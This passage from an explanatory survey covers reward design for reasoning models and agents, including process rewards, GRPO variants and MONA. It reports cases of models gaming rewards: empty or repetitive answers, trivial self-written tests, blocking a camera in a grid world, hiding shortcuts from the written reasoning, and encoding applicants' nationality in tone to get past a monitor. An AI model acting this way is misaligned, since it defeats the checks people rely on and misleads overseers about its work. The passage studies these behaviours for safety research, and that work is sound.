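Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found a second way in which a wrong reward can train better than the right one. In a simple model of policy gradient, where every answer has its own adjustable score inside the policy, that score rises at the rate

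probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The policy's average reward is about −0.82. The mediocre answer's score rises at a rate of 0.162, almost 90 times as fast as the best answer's rate of 0.0018. The mediocre answer soon takes up nearly all the probability, and learning almost stops because the average reward is already close to 0.8. This is the second sense of "myopic" from the beginning, in which a reward that the learner gets early and often crowds out a better one.

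If the training reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy does not get stuck on it and moves directly to the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. By the same reasoning, a reward model that gives a middling score to a bad but common answer can delay learning for a long time, even though the best answer still scores highest and the best policy has not changed. In their model, errors on answers that the policy almost never gives have little effect over a limited period of training.

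They tested the idea on prompts with two formatting rules, such as a rule that the answer must begin with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each rule the answer followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one rule was much easier than the other at the start, a language model trained with the half-point reward sometimes learned only the easy rule, but it learned both with the stricter reward. When the rules were about equally hard, both rewards worked. In a few cases with unequal rules, the half-point reward worked better, so the starting probabilities don't fully explain the results.

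Shang and colleagues also tried to use the theory to build a better test of reward models. Their version of accuracy ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answer scores below the policy's average, since training will seldom make such an answer more likely. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared both measures of accuracy with the gains in true reward. The new measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

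## Step-by-step rewards for language models that reason and use tools

The reward models used in RLHF score a finished answer. But a language model may write dozens of steps before it finishes a mathematics problem, and an agent that operates a computer may issue dozens of commands before it produces a result to score. A designer can train either one on the final result alone or give each step its own score.

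### One check at the end or a score for every step

A verifiable reward comes from a rule that checks the outcome. In mathematics, the rule usually gives 1 if the model's final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. The rule doesn't use a neural network, whose errors the model could exploit. But it requires problems with known answers, and a score of 0 doesn't show where a solution went wrong.

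A process reward model is a neural network that reads a solution up to a given step and scores that step. Designers can train it on human judgements of individual steps, or they can have a language model finish the solution many times from the same point and train on how often it reaches the right answer. Both methods are expensive.

Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained a model on human labels for each step and used its scores to select the best of several finished answers, according to *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 lists process reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts.

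### Learning from differences between attempts

Many recent systems train a language model by comparing several of its attempts at one prompt. The standard method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes G attempts, each attempt i receives a reward R_i, and its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The group's average does the job of a value function, so the designer doesn't have to train one.

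Suppose one attempt in eight passes the final check. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.38. Every step in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, whether or not the step helped. An attempt that went wrong only at the last step therefore gets the same −0.38 as one that went wrong at the first.

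If all eight attempts fail, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The reward variance is then zero, which is the extreme case of the low variance that slowed learning in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

If a model solves a task with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G, wasting the group. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TEV* that with eight attempts per group, 66% of groups are wasted if the model succeeds 5% of the time, and 92% if it succeeds 1% of the time. Doubling the group to 16 attempts still wastes 44% of groups at a success rate of 5%. A designer can discard these groups and draw other prompts, but then the model trains mostly on tasks it can already solve sometimes.

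Step scores offer a way out, because two failed attempts rarely have identical scores at every step. The difficulty lies in combining the scores.

### Why adding up step scores goes wrong

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a collection of human judgements about individual steps in mathematical solutions. They then used the reward model to train three small language models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

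The usual method adds up step scores like any other reward, so the value of a step is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Cheng and colleagues show the effect on one solution from training, in which the model had to rotate a complex number around a point. The first three steps are "thinking" about the problem, and the other six carry out the calculation. The process reward model gave four of those six a negative score.

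| Step | Score | Sum of this and later scores | Value set by the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

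The values in the third column omit the comparison with other attempts. Training on them makes all three thinking steps more likely and all six solving steps less likely, including the two that the process reward model scored highly. After enough updates, the language model writes only thinking steps and never solves the problem.

The scores are sensible, but their sum is the wrong objective. If the model had stopped after step 3, it would have collected 0.97 + 0.75 + 0.99 = 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole solution. Writing more thinking steps would have raised the total again. This is also why the boat in CoastRunners circled for points.

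### Letting the worst step set the value

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, values a solution by its worst step. If step w has the lowest score of the n steps, the value of step t is

min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w,

where r_t is the score of step t. The idea comes from answer selection, where researchers commonly rank solutions by their lowest step score. One false step can ruin a derivation, however good the others are. The steps before the worst one led up to it, so they share its value. The steps after it can't change the minimum, so they get nothing.

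In the example, step 7 is the worst, and the last column of the table gives −0.70 to every step up to that point. The thinking steps are no longer rewarded for a solution that failed. Values also stay within the range of a single score, so the model can't raise them by writing more steps.

To avoid rewriting the training program, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight and then add up the results as usual:

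weight of step i = exp(−r_i/T) / (the sum of exp(−r_j/T) over all steps j).

Low scores get large weights. As the setting T approaches 0, the worst step gets all the weight and the sum matches the formula above. Training used T = 0.1, which in the example would give step 7 about 82% of the weight and step 5, the second worst, about 15%.

However, the worst-step rule can still reward a response that doesn't solve the problem. A response containing only the three thinking steps has a minimum of 0.75, which is higher than that of any solution with a bad step. The rule stops the model from learning this shortcut from its failed solutions, but an empty or harmless response would still score well if the model happened to produce one.

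### What happened in training

Cheng and colleagues trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. They compared step scores alone, a verifiable reward alone, and a mixture of the two. The mixture used step scores on every problem and a verifiable reward on a randomly chosen tenth of them.

With summed step scores, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and adding the verifiable reward did not prevent it. By step 80, the models' average score on five sets of competition problems had fallen to about 30%, below the 39.5% from before training. With the worst-step rule, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. These are the average scores, in per cent, of the best saved version from each run:

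| Starting model | Before training | Step scores, worst-step rule | Verifiable reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |

Step scores did about as well as the verifiable reward, and the runs that used them reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. This figure doesn't include the effort of collecting human labels or the compute needed to run a second network on every solution. Still, the result supports the usual argument that dense rewards speed up learning when the designer combines them properly.

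The best run, which combined both rewards, averaged 53.3% across the five problem sets, 5 points more than the verifiable reward alone. Of that lead, 4.5 points come from one set, AMC23, where the combined rewards reached 82.5% and the verifiable reward 60%. AMC23 is small enough for a few lucky answers to change its percentage a good deal, which makes the lead less certain. On the other four sets, the combined rewards gained 3.2, 0.3 and 2.3 points and lost 3.3. The stronger evidence for combining the rewards is that it also gave the best results with the other two starting models, beating the verifiable reward by 2.7 and 3.8 points.

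### Three ways to exploit a process reward model

Cheng and colleagues observed three kinds of reward hacking:

- **Thinking without solving.** The model writes high-scoring thinking steps and no solution, as the summed scores encourage it to do.
- **One enormous step.** In an alternative version of the algorithm, every step lost an amount equal to the average step score of the other attempts. Solutions with many steps lost more, so the model learned to put everything into a single step, which left the process reward model nothing to check one step at a time.
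- **No steps at all.** The model replies with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty response. The process reward model reads from left to right and doesn't know that nothing will follow, so it finds no fault with the reply.

The worst-step rule addressed the first problem, and a baseline that did not depend on the number of steps addressed the second. The third problem appeared in every run that used step scores alone. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it appeared at training step 270, when the process reward model's score rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The fixed reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments failed in a similar way.

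Checking a tenth of the answers was enough to prevent these empty replies, because they never match a known answer. But in another run, with the step scores doubled, the model began to write very long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The check marked them correct, and training collapsed within five updates. When Cheng and colleagues gave such solutions a reward of 0, the model began to produce kinds of repetition that their detector missed. A check on only the final answer can't penalise the text before it, and the process reward model's training data contained no repetition of this kind.

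### Planning a trip with different rewards

By 2026, researchers were applying the same training methods to agents that call tools. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares four rewards, all based on fixed rules. The experiment therefore tests how detailed a reward should be, not whether it should be learned.

In the test environment, TravelPlanner, the agent receives a travel request, searches a database with six tools, including one for flights, and then writes an itinerary. A program checks the plan against common-sense rules, such as listing only places that exist in the database, and against the user's requirements, such as a budget. The plan succeeds only if it passes every check.

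The dense reward is the sum of the share of checks passed in each group, a point for each group passed in full, and a point for overall success. The semi-sparse reward leaves out the shares. The success-only reward gives a point if the whole plan succeeds, and the staged reward starts as the dense one and changes to success-only during training. "Dense" here refers to how detailed the score is, since the agent receives all four rewards at the end of an attempt.

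Each model first learned from about 1,200 successful plans written by a larger model, then trained with GRPO on 1,000 requests. The researchers tested it on 1,000 other travel requests. They also tested it on seven sets of factual questions, which it had to answer by searching Wikipedia. The table gives success on travel requests, then average accuracy on the questions, in per cent:

| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
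|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9 / 11.5 | 12.2 / 30.7 | 19.7 / 41.9 |
| Dense | 33.1 / 24.3 | 47.0 / 31.6 | 62.8 / 36.7 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 / 25.6 | 48.2 / 34.2 | 58.9 / 42.9 |
| Success only | 33.8 / 21.8 | 46.6 / 31.6 | 60.9 / 38.7 |
| Staged | 34.9 / 16.9 | 49.9 / 35.0 | 57.0 / 41.1 |

On travel requests, the staged reward worked best for the two smaller models and the dense reward worked best for the largest. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need guidance in stages, while larger ones can use detailed feedback directly. They also note that the success-only reward was never the best.

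These differences are mostly small. With 1,000 test requests, chance alone can easily produce a two-point gap between equally good agents. The success-only reward trailed the best one by 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points, so it was nearly as good in practice. The 5.8-point gap between the dense and staged rewards for the largest model is harder to explain by chance in the test requests, although training runs also vary.

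The initial training on successful plans probably explains why the success-only reward worked so well. If all requests were equally hard, then at the success rates in the first row, all eight attempts would fail for about 56% of requests with the smallest model and 17% with the largest, so even the smallest model had some successful plans to learn from. When the researchers trained the middle-sized model only on hard requests, with the staged reward, its success rate fell from 49.9% to 25.9% because successful plans had become too rare.

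Changing the learning algorithm helped the smallest model more than changing the reward did. With the semi-sparse reward, GRPO reached 30.1%. An algorithm that discards groups with identical rewards reached 36.9%, and one that tries more continuations where the model is uncertain reached 37.5%. Both scores are higher than those for every reward in the table. For the largest model, both algorithms did worse than plain GRPO. This pattern is consistent with a failure of exploration that mainly affects weak models.

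The dense reward gave the largest model its best travel results but lowered its accuracy on the factual questions from 41.9% to 36.7%, while the semi-sparse reward raised accuracy slightly. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to overly dense rewards, which they think fit the model too closely to travel planning. But the success-only reward also lowered accuracy, to 38.7%, so density can't be the whole explanation. With the smallest model, the staged reward produced the best travel results and the lowest accuracy on the questions of the four rewards. A designer who cares about both tasks would need to measure both, since travel results were a poor predictor of accuracy on the questions.

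### Progress measured against a known solution

Hu and colleagues worked on tasks too hard for an agent to learn from a final check alone. In one, the agent has to turn six months of messy retail records into a clean database. A program generates the correct database, then damages the files that the agent will receive. Because the program starts from the correct database, it can also compute the correct result of every intermediate stage.

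After each turn, another program compares the agent's files with these results and calculates a progress score Φ between 0 and 1. The score therefore comes from code with access to the right answer, not from a learned model. Credit for each stage is capped by the weakest stage it depends on, so a correct total built on wrong records gets no credit. Hu and colleagues also tested 14 attempts to game the score, and all received 0.

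In a test of how much information the final check misses, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters attempted each of 12 versions of the retail task eight times before training and eight times after. None of the 192 attempts passed, so the final reward gave every attempt an advantage of zero in all 24 groups of eight. The progress scores differed within every group, with attempts ending at scores such as 0.05, 0.26, 0.69 and 0.90. One agent completed the database but never submitted it.

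The measurement shows that progress scores can rank failed attempts. But a model may still be far from success even when its failures can be ranked, since the trained model also failed all 96 of its attempts at this task.

#### How the shaping changes the objective

The agent's reward for a turn is a quarter of the change in Φ. These changes add up, so an attempt earns

1 if it passes + 0.25 × Φ at the end.

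Unlike standard potential-based shaping, this formula keeps the potential of the final state. Setting it to zero would give every failed attempt a total of 0 again, so Hu and colleagues deliberately give up the standard form's guarantee.

An attempt that passes earns 1.25 and one that fails earns at most 0.25, so no single failure can beat a success. Averages over many attempts are another matter. Suppose policy A passes 10% of the time and its failures end at an average progress of 0.9, while policy B passes 20% of the time and its failures achieve nothing. Their average rewards are

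A: 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.33

B: 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25.

The reward is higher for A, even though B succeeds twice as often. Hu and colleagues prove that such a reversal can occur only if the two pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. Most pass rates on hard tasks are below 20%, and any two rates that low are close enough for a reversal to be possible.

#### The control experiment

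The practical test of step-by-step rewards is to train on the same tasks with the final reward alone and compare strict pass rates, which don't count partial progress. Hu and colleagues did this with a 9-billion-parameter model. They evaluated it on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, with five attempts per task.

| Training | Average graded score | Share of attempts fully solved | Share of tasks solved at least once |
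|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Final reward only | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Final reward plus level of progress at every turn | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Final reward plus change in progress | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The model learned almost nothing when trained on the final reward alone, which fits the argument about wasted groups. This training also used nearly twice as much computation per step, 16.7 GPU-hours compared with 9.0, because the program kept discarding groups in which all attempts scored the same.

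The control shows no sign that the progress reward lowered the pass rate, but it is a weak test because it has only 18 tasks. The agent solved two of them (0.11) with the progress reward and one with the final reward alone. The graded score improved most clearly, but it gives partial credit, so it could rise even if the agent only got better at completing parts of tasks. We would need a larger set of tasks to rule out the reversal in the example above.

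The third row shows that a small change in the formula can cause problems. Rewarding the level of progress at every turn gives the agent repeated credit for work it has already done, and more of those agents ran out of space before submitting. Rewarding only the change in progress removes the incentive to take extra turns.

After training on the full set of tasks, the model with 27 billion parameters solved five of 18 benchmark tasks at least once, up from three, matching the much larger GPT-6 Astra. On 18 tasks from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, the share of its attempts that succeeded rose from 4% to 10%. Hu and colleagues compared the rewards only on the smaller model, so these gains could come from the new tasks as well as from the progress reward.

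### Crediting the steps before the first mistake

An agent that operates a phone faces a similar problem, because one wrong tap can spoil a long sequence of correct ones. In *SOLAR-RL*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent on 15,000 recorded demonstrations, without using a live phone.

At each recorded screen, the model proposes eight actions. The program links the first proposals from all the screens into one simulated attempt, the second proposals into another, and so on. It compares each action with the expert's, for example by checking whether a tap lands close enough to the right place, and ends the attempt at the first invalid action.

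SOLAR-RL gives a positive reward to the steps before the invalid step and a penalty to the invalid step. It then adjusts the rewards of the valid steps so that the attempt's total matches a target. The target is higher if the actions were accurate, the attempt got further along the expert's route, and it completed the task. RUDDER also divides a fixed total among steps, but its network learns the division from past returns, whereas SOLAR-RL gets it from expert labels.

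Zhou and colleagues compared this with GRPO trained on one reward for the whole attempt. Under GRPO, the average score for individual actions improved at first but collapsed after about 600 training steps. With the new reward, the score rose steadily to about 0.75. The agent also got better at using the phone's "back" button, which it needs to recover from a mistake.

The advantage was larger on longer tasks. For tasks of 6 to 13 steps that required the agent to work out the steps itself, accuracy reached about 70%, compared with 66% to 67% for GRPO. For tasks of at least 14 steps, it peaked at about 66%, compared with GRPO's 58% to 60%. Both agents had first practised individual actions, so a better start does not explain the gap.

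Both these accuracies and the reward measure agreement with recorded expert actions, so an agent that found a different but valid route would lose reward in training and score lower on the test. AndroidWorld is a harder test because the agent has to complete tasks in working apps. The SOLAR-RL agent succeeded 33.7% of the time on AndroidWorld. UI-Venus, another agent trained on recorded data, reached 49.1% using a dataset with nearly four times as many steps, and GUI-Owl, which also learned from live interaction, reached 66.4%.

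Zhou and colleagues suggest that a learned model could provide labels where expert labels don't exist, but warn that it would introduce noise and reward hacking. The experiment therefore supports crediting the steps before a mistake, provided that the designer can reliably find the mistake.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Scoring each step can also cause problems when developers use the scored text for another purpose. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, and developers read these thoughts to check whether a model is taking improper shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning.

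The measurements appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. The run was small and did not produce a released model. During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but its solutions showed 26% more signs of shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

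The 61% refers to how often the model used such language. The share of its shortcuts that it mentioned fell less, from 88.8% to 63.6%. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour got somewhat worse.

In a comparable run, the part of the training system that assigned the penalty could not see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports the explanation that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Two small runs can't establish how large the effect would be in a released model. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning, which keeps that text available for detecting shortcuts that the reward has missed.

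## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In most of the cases so far, agents did badly because they took too little account of the future, and a learned reward made up for it. But foresight can also do harm. If a flaw in the reward takes several steps to exploit, only an agent that values later rewards has a reason to take the first step. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", therefore makes agents short-sighted on purpose. The agent learns only from the score for its next step, but that score includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later.

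### Removing the payment for a scheme

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return by combining two or more steps that would not produce it separately. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then do something the sensor would have caught. MONA does nothing to prevent single-step reward hacking, such as flattering a user to get a better rating.

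Designers usually repair a flawed reward after they notice bad behaviour, but they can't do this if they don't recognise the model's scheme. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning also suggests that punishing the visible signs of a scheme can teach a model to hide them. MONA doesn't depend on anyone recognising the scheme.

In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximises

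r(s, a) + the expected value of (γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of later steps. MONA drops the later rewards and maximises

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a).

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects, made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent is myopic in the textbook sense, with a discount factor of 0. In practice, the training program treats each step as a complete episode. The agent can still gain by making its current action look good to the overseer, but not by arranging a higher score for a later action.

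Approval is a form of reward shaping, and the ideal approval works like the ideal potential. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the short-sighted agent is optimal if r^A equals the expected optimal value of the next state. They also prove that if r^A is the value an expert would obtain from the next state, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it compares all actions at each step, including ones the expert would not choose.

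This method can miss a good plan that the overseer can't foresee. In the budget example, an overseer who doesn't know that the better item is coming gives waiting an approval of 0, and the agent buys the worse one. An ordinary agent could still discover the better item by trial and error. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took it for a blunder. A human overseer would probably have scored it badly, so an agent trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it.

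### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox is a small test of this idea. The agent moves around a 4×4 grid with two boxes and is supposed to push one of them into a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera points along the bottom row towards the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The training reward is 1 for each box in the hole and −0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps.

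While the camera works, the agent can score only once. But it can push one box in front of the camera and then get both boxes into the hole. The step penalties never add up to more than 0.5, so blocking the camera earns at least 1.5, while the intended behaviour earns less than 1. Wherever the agent has time to block the camera, the best policy under the reward as written does so, which makes the reward a wrong objective.

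To simulate an overseer, Farquhar and colleagues computed the best policy under a corrected reward that takes away 1 for a second box. They used that policy's value function as the approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data they released, for agents trained with PPO:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Intended behaviour | Failed |
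|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The contrast is stark, but the approval comes from a policy that already solves the task correctly, so an agent that follows it step by step should do well. The result does show that the agent has no reason to set up the scheme when its training leaves out the later payoff.

In other experiments on the same grid, Farquhar and colleagues kept the approval fixed and let the agent count rewards from more steps ahead. As this horizon grew, more agents blocked the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, but an intermediate horizon still gave good results without blocking. In a version where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe. A designer can't rely on this in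 a real task, because nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest harmful scheme takes.

One set of agents started with a policy that always blocked the camera. With MONA, they unlearned it in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. MONA can therefore remove this scheme from agents that have already learned it, as well as keep agents from discovering it.

However, the short horizon removes only the agent's reason to prepare a scheme. By the formula above, an agent that happened to find the camera already blocked and a second box next to the hole would still push the box in for the immediate point.

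### Easy tests and hidden nationalities

The other two environments used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps per episode. Farquhar and colleagues gave both kinds of training the same rewards. Ordinary training passed the reward for the second step back to the first, and MONA did not, so the comparison isolates the effect of the horizon.

In the first environment, the model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The reward for the code was the fraction of the model's own tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character.

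After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it repeated one test ten times with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order, and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on repeating a test and writing code that returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less of the training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

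An example with partly invented numbers shows how the incentive changes. The reward for the tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for the code. Suppose a thorough set of tests contains one wrong answer and scores 0.93, and the code passes 60% of those tests. Suppose also that a trivial set scores 1, and the code passes all of it.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for writing the tests | 0.093 | 0.1 |
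| Reward for the code, before the length penalty | 0.6 | 1 |
| Total that ordinary training uses to judge the tests | 0.693 | 1.1 |
| Total that MONA uses to judge the tests | 0.093 | 0.1 |

MONA shrinks the advantage of trivial tests from 0.407 to 0.007, but nothing in the reward favours thorough tests. The MONA agent's more varied tests probably came from Gemini's earlier training, which MONA left mostly unchanged. This approval was good enough here, but a model that didn't already tend to write varied tests might have needed better approval.

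In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers generated the applications so that nationality predicted the right answer every time (Welsh applicants should be accepted and English ones rejected), while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted the model to ignore nationality when making the decision. A monitor, also a copy of Gemini, penalised any hint of nationality in the summary.

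A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA averaged roughly 0.4. The ordinary agent scored well above that, even though the monitor almost never objected to its summaries.

The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary was favorable and mentioned her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary was negative and mentioned "very little disposable income". Over the whole dataset, swapping the nationalities sharply reduced the ordinary agent's score and left the MONA agent's unchanged, which is strong evidence that only the ordinary agent was using nationality.

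A model can evidently learn to conceal what it is doing even without pressure from a monitor. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, yet the ordinary agent still used tone to convey the information. They think Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, so the agent learned to use tone first.

These tasks are small and artificial, and the researchers built them to contain a tempting scheme. In the programming task, they told the model that it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it. Another environment gave no clear result. In it, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, with the agents taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents tried this, for example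 by signalling a high spending limit with an opening bid of 0.0001. But they went back to bidding up to their limits, as they also did under MONA, so ordinary training does not always settle on a profitable scheme.

### Approval that depends on results

An overseer could give better advice after seeing how an action turned out. Farquhar and colleagues argue that basing approval on outcomes would bring the danger back, and they tested one version of this with the loan applications. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. The agent could not coordinate with its own later step, but it soon learned to influence the frozen model by again putting nationality into the tone of the summary. The frozen model's decisions followed the tone.

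They list six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer judges an action | How a harmful scheme could earn approval |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | The overseer would have to find the first step useful for an honest plan |
| Predicts its value if the agent continues | The overseer would have to see some apparent benefit in it |
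| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from cheating |
| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | The agent may steer the overseer into completing the scheme unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any scheme that works in the simulator can succeed |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | The incentives are those of ordinary training |

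The last row follows from the two objectives. If the approval equals the discounted rewards that the agent goes on to collect, r^I + r^A is the full return, and the short-sighted agent optimises the same objective as a far-sighted one. Farquhar and colleagues conjecture that as approval gets closer to those rewards, safety generally falls and the reward the agent collects rises. The loan experiment supports the conjecture at one point on this scale, and Farquhar and colleagues leave the rest to future work.

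Several learned rewards from earlier cases lie towards the unsafe end, including RewardNet and the process reward models trained on how often a solution ends in the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly rule out deriving step scores from outcomes in this way. Depending on outcomes helped RewardNet, because the advertiser cared about the value won over a day, but it becomes a problem when cheating can produce a high measured outcome.

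### Learning the approval

The exact approval in Camera Dropbox required a correct policy for the whole grid, which no designer of a realistic task has. Heath, an independent researcher, extended the released code to test five kinds of approval:

- exact approval
- exact approval with random noise
- a deliberately misspecified version
- approval from a learned classifier
- approval from a learned classifier with calibrated probabilities.

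The learned versions use two simple classifiers that take the time step, the state and the action as input. One estimates the probability that the agent is on its way to the intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it is on its way to blocking the camera. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

No learned version led to strong reward hacking. In the best run, which used a calibrated classifier and a horizon of one step, Heath observed no hacking, but the agent did what the designer intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

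The absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agents for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The best run had 1,536 steps, enough for only about 31 full-length episodes. Its average true return was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 that an agent gets for wandering until time runs out. An agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has little chance to discover a scheme that involves two. Heath makes the same point and also notes that most results come from single runs.

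The comparison with ordinary training has the same weakness, because the 91.5% hacking rate comes from the original long runs. Training ordinary agents for the same 1,536 steps would show whether they had time to learn to block the camera. If they hadn't, the zero hacking rate would not be evidence that the approval made a difference.

With longer training, the agent might learn the task properly, or it might find states where the classifiers are wrong, since a learned approval can be over-optimised like any other learned reward. Heath's classifiers also need examples that someone has already labelled as hacking. That is reasonable in a grid world, but MONA is meant for schemes that the overseer can't recognise. A better test would train the approval on an overseer's predictions about individual steps, without telling the overseer which episodes ended in a hack.

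### The price of a short horizon

In DeWeese and Qu's two-path grid, longer trials let the agent escape an inferior path. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon let the agent discover how to block the camera. In both cases, the learning algorithm finds a sequence of steps that is rewarded only at the end. Whether this is desirable depends on whether that reward is right.

A short horizon mostly just lowers performance when the reward is reliable. But if the reward is easy to exploit and people can judge single steps fairly well, it may be worthwhile to give up some good strategies that people wouldn't have anticipated. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They advised developers to try better monitoring first, except where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable.

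The designer also has to decide what counts as a step. If the programming agent had written its tests and its code in one step, MONA would not have discouraged the scheme, because all of it would have fitted inside that step. Very small steps are easier to judge, but the overseer has to score many more of them and supply more of the plan. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that lists MONA among the remedies for deception, traces many hacks by language-model agents to rewards that check only the final result. Replacing such a reward with approval for every step could take an overseer a lot of time.

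Even a perfectly trained MONA agent may stumble on the first part of a scheme because that part looks useful in itself, and then complete the rest within its short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues also construct a small decision problem in which looking one step ahead earns 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91, so a longer horizon doesn't always collect more reward. A language model may also have acquired long-term aims from other parts of its training. MONA doesn't remove those aims, though it gives the model no new reason to pursue a long scheme. In a related objection from 2020, the researcher Richard Ngo warned that a model trained myopically could still learn to plan within a single step.

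The training reward can also discourage developers from adopting MONA. In the programming task, the agent that cheated had the higher training reward, and only separate tests showed that its code was worse. A developer without such tests would see MONA lower the reward and might well switch back to ordinary training.
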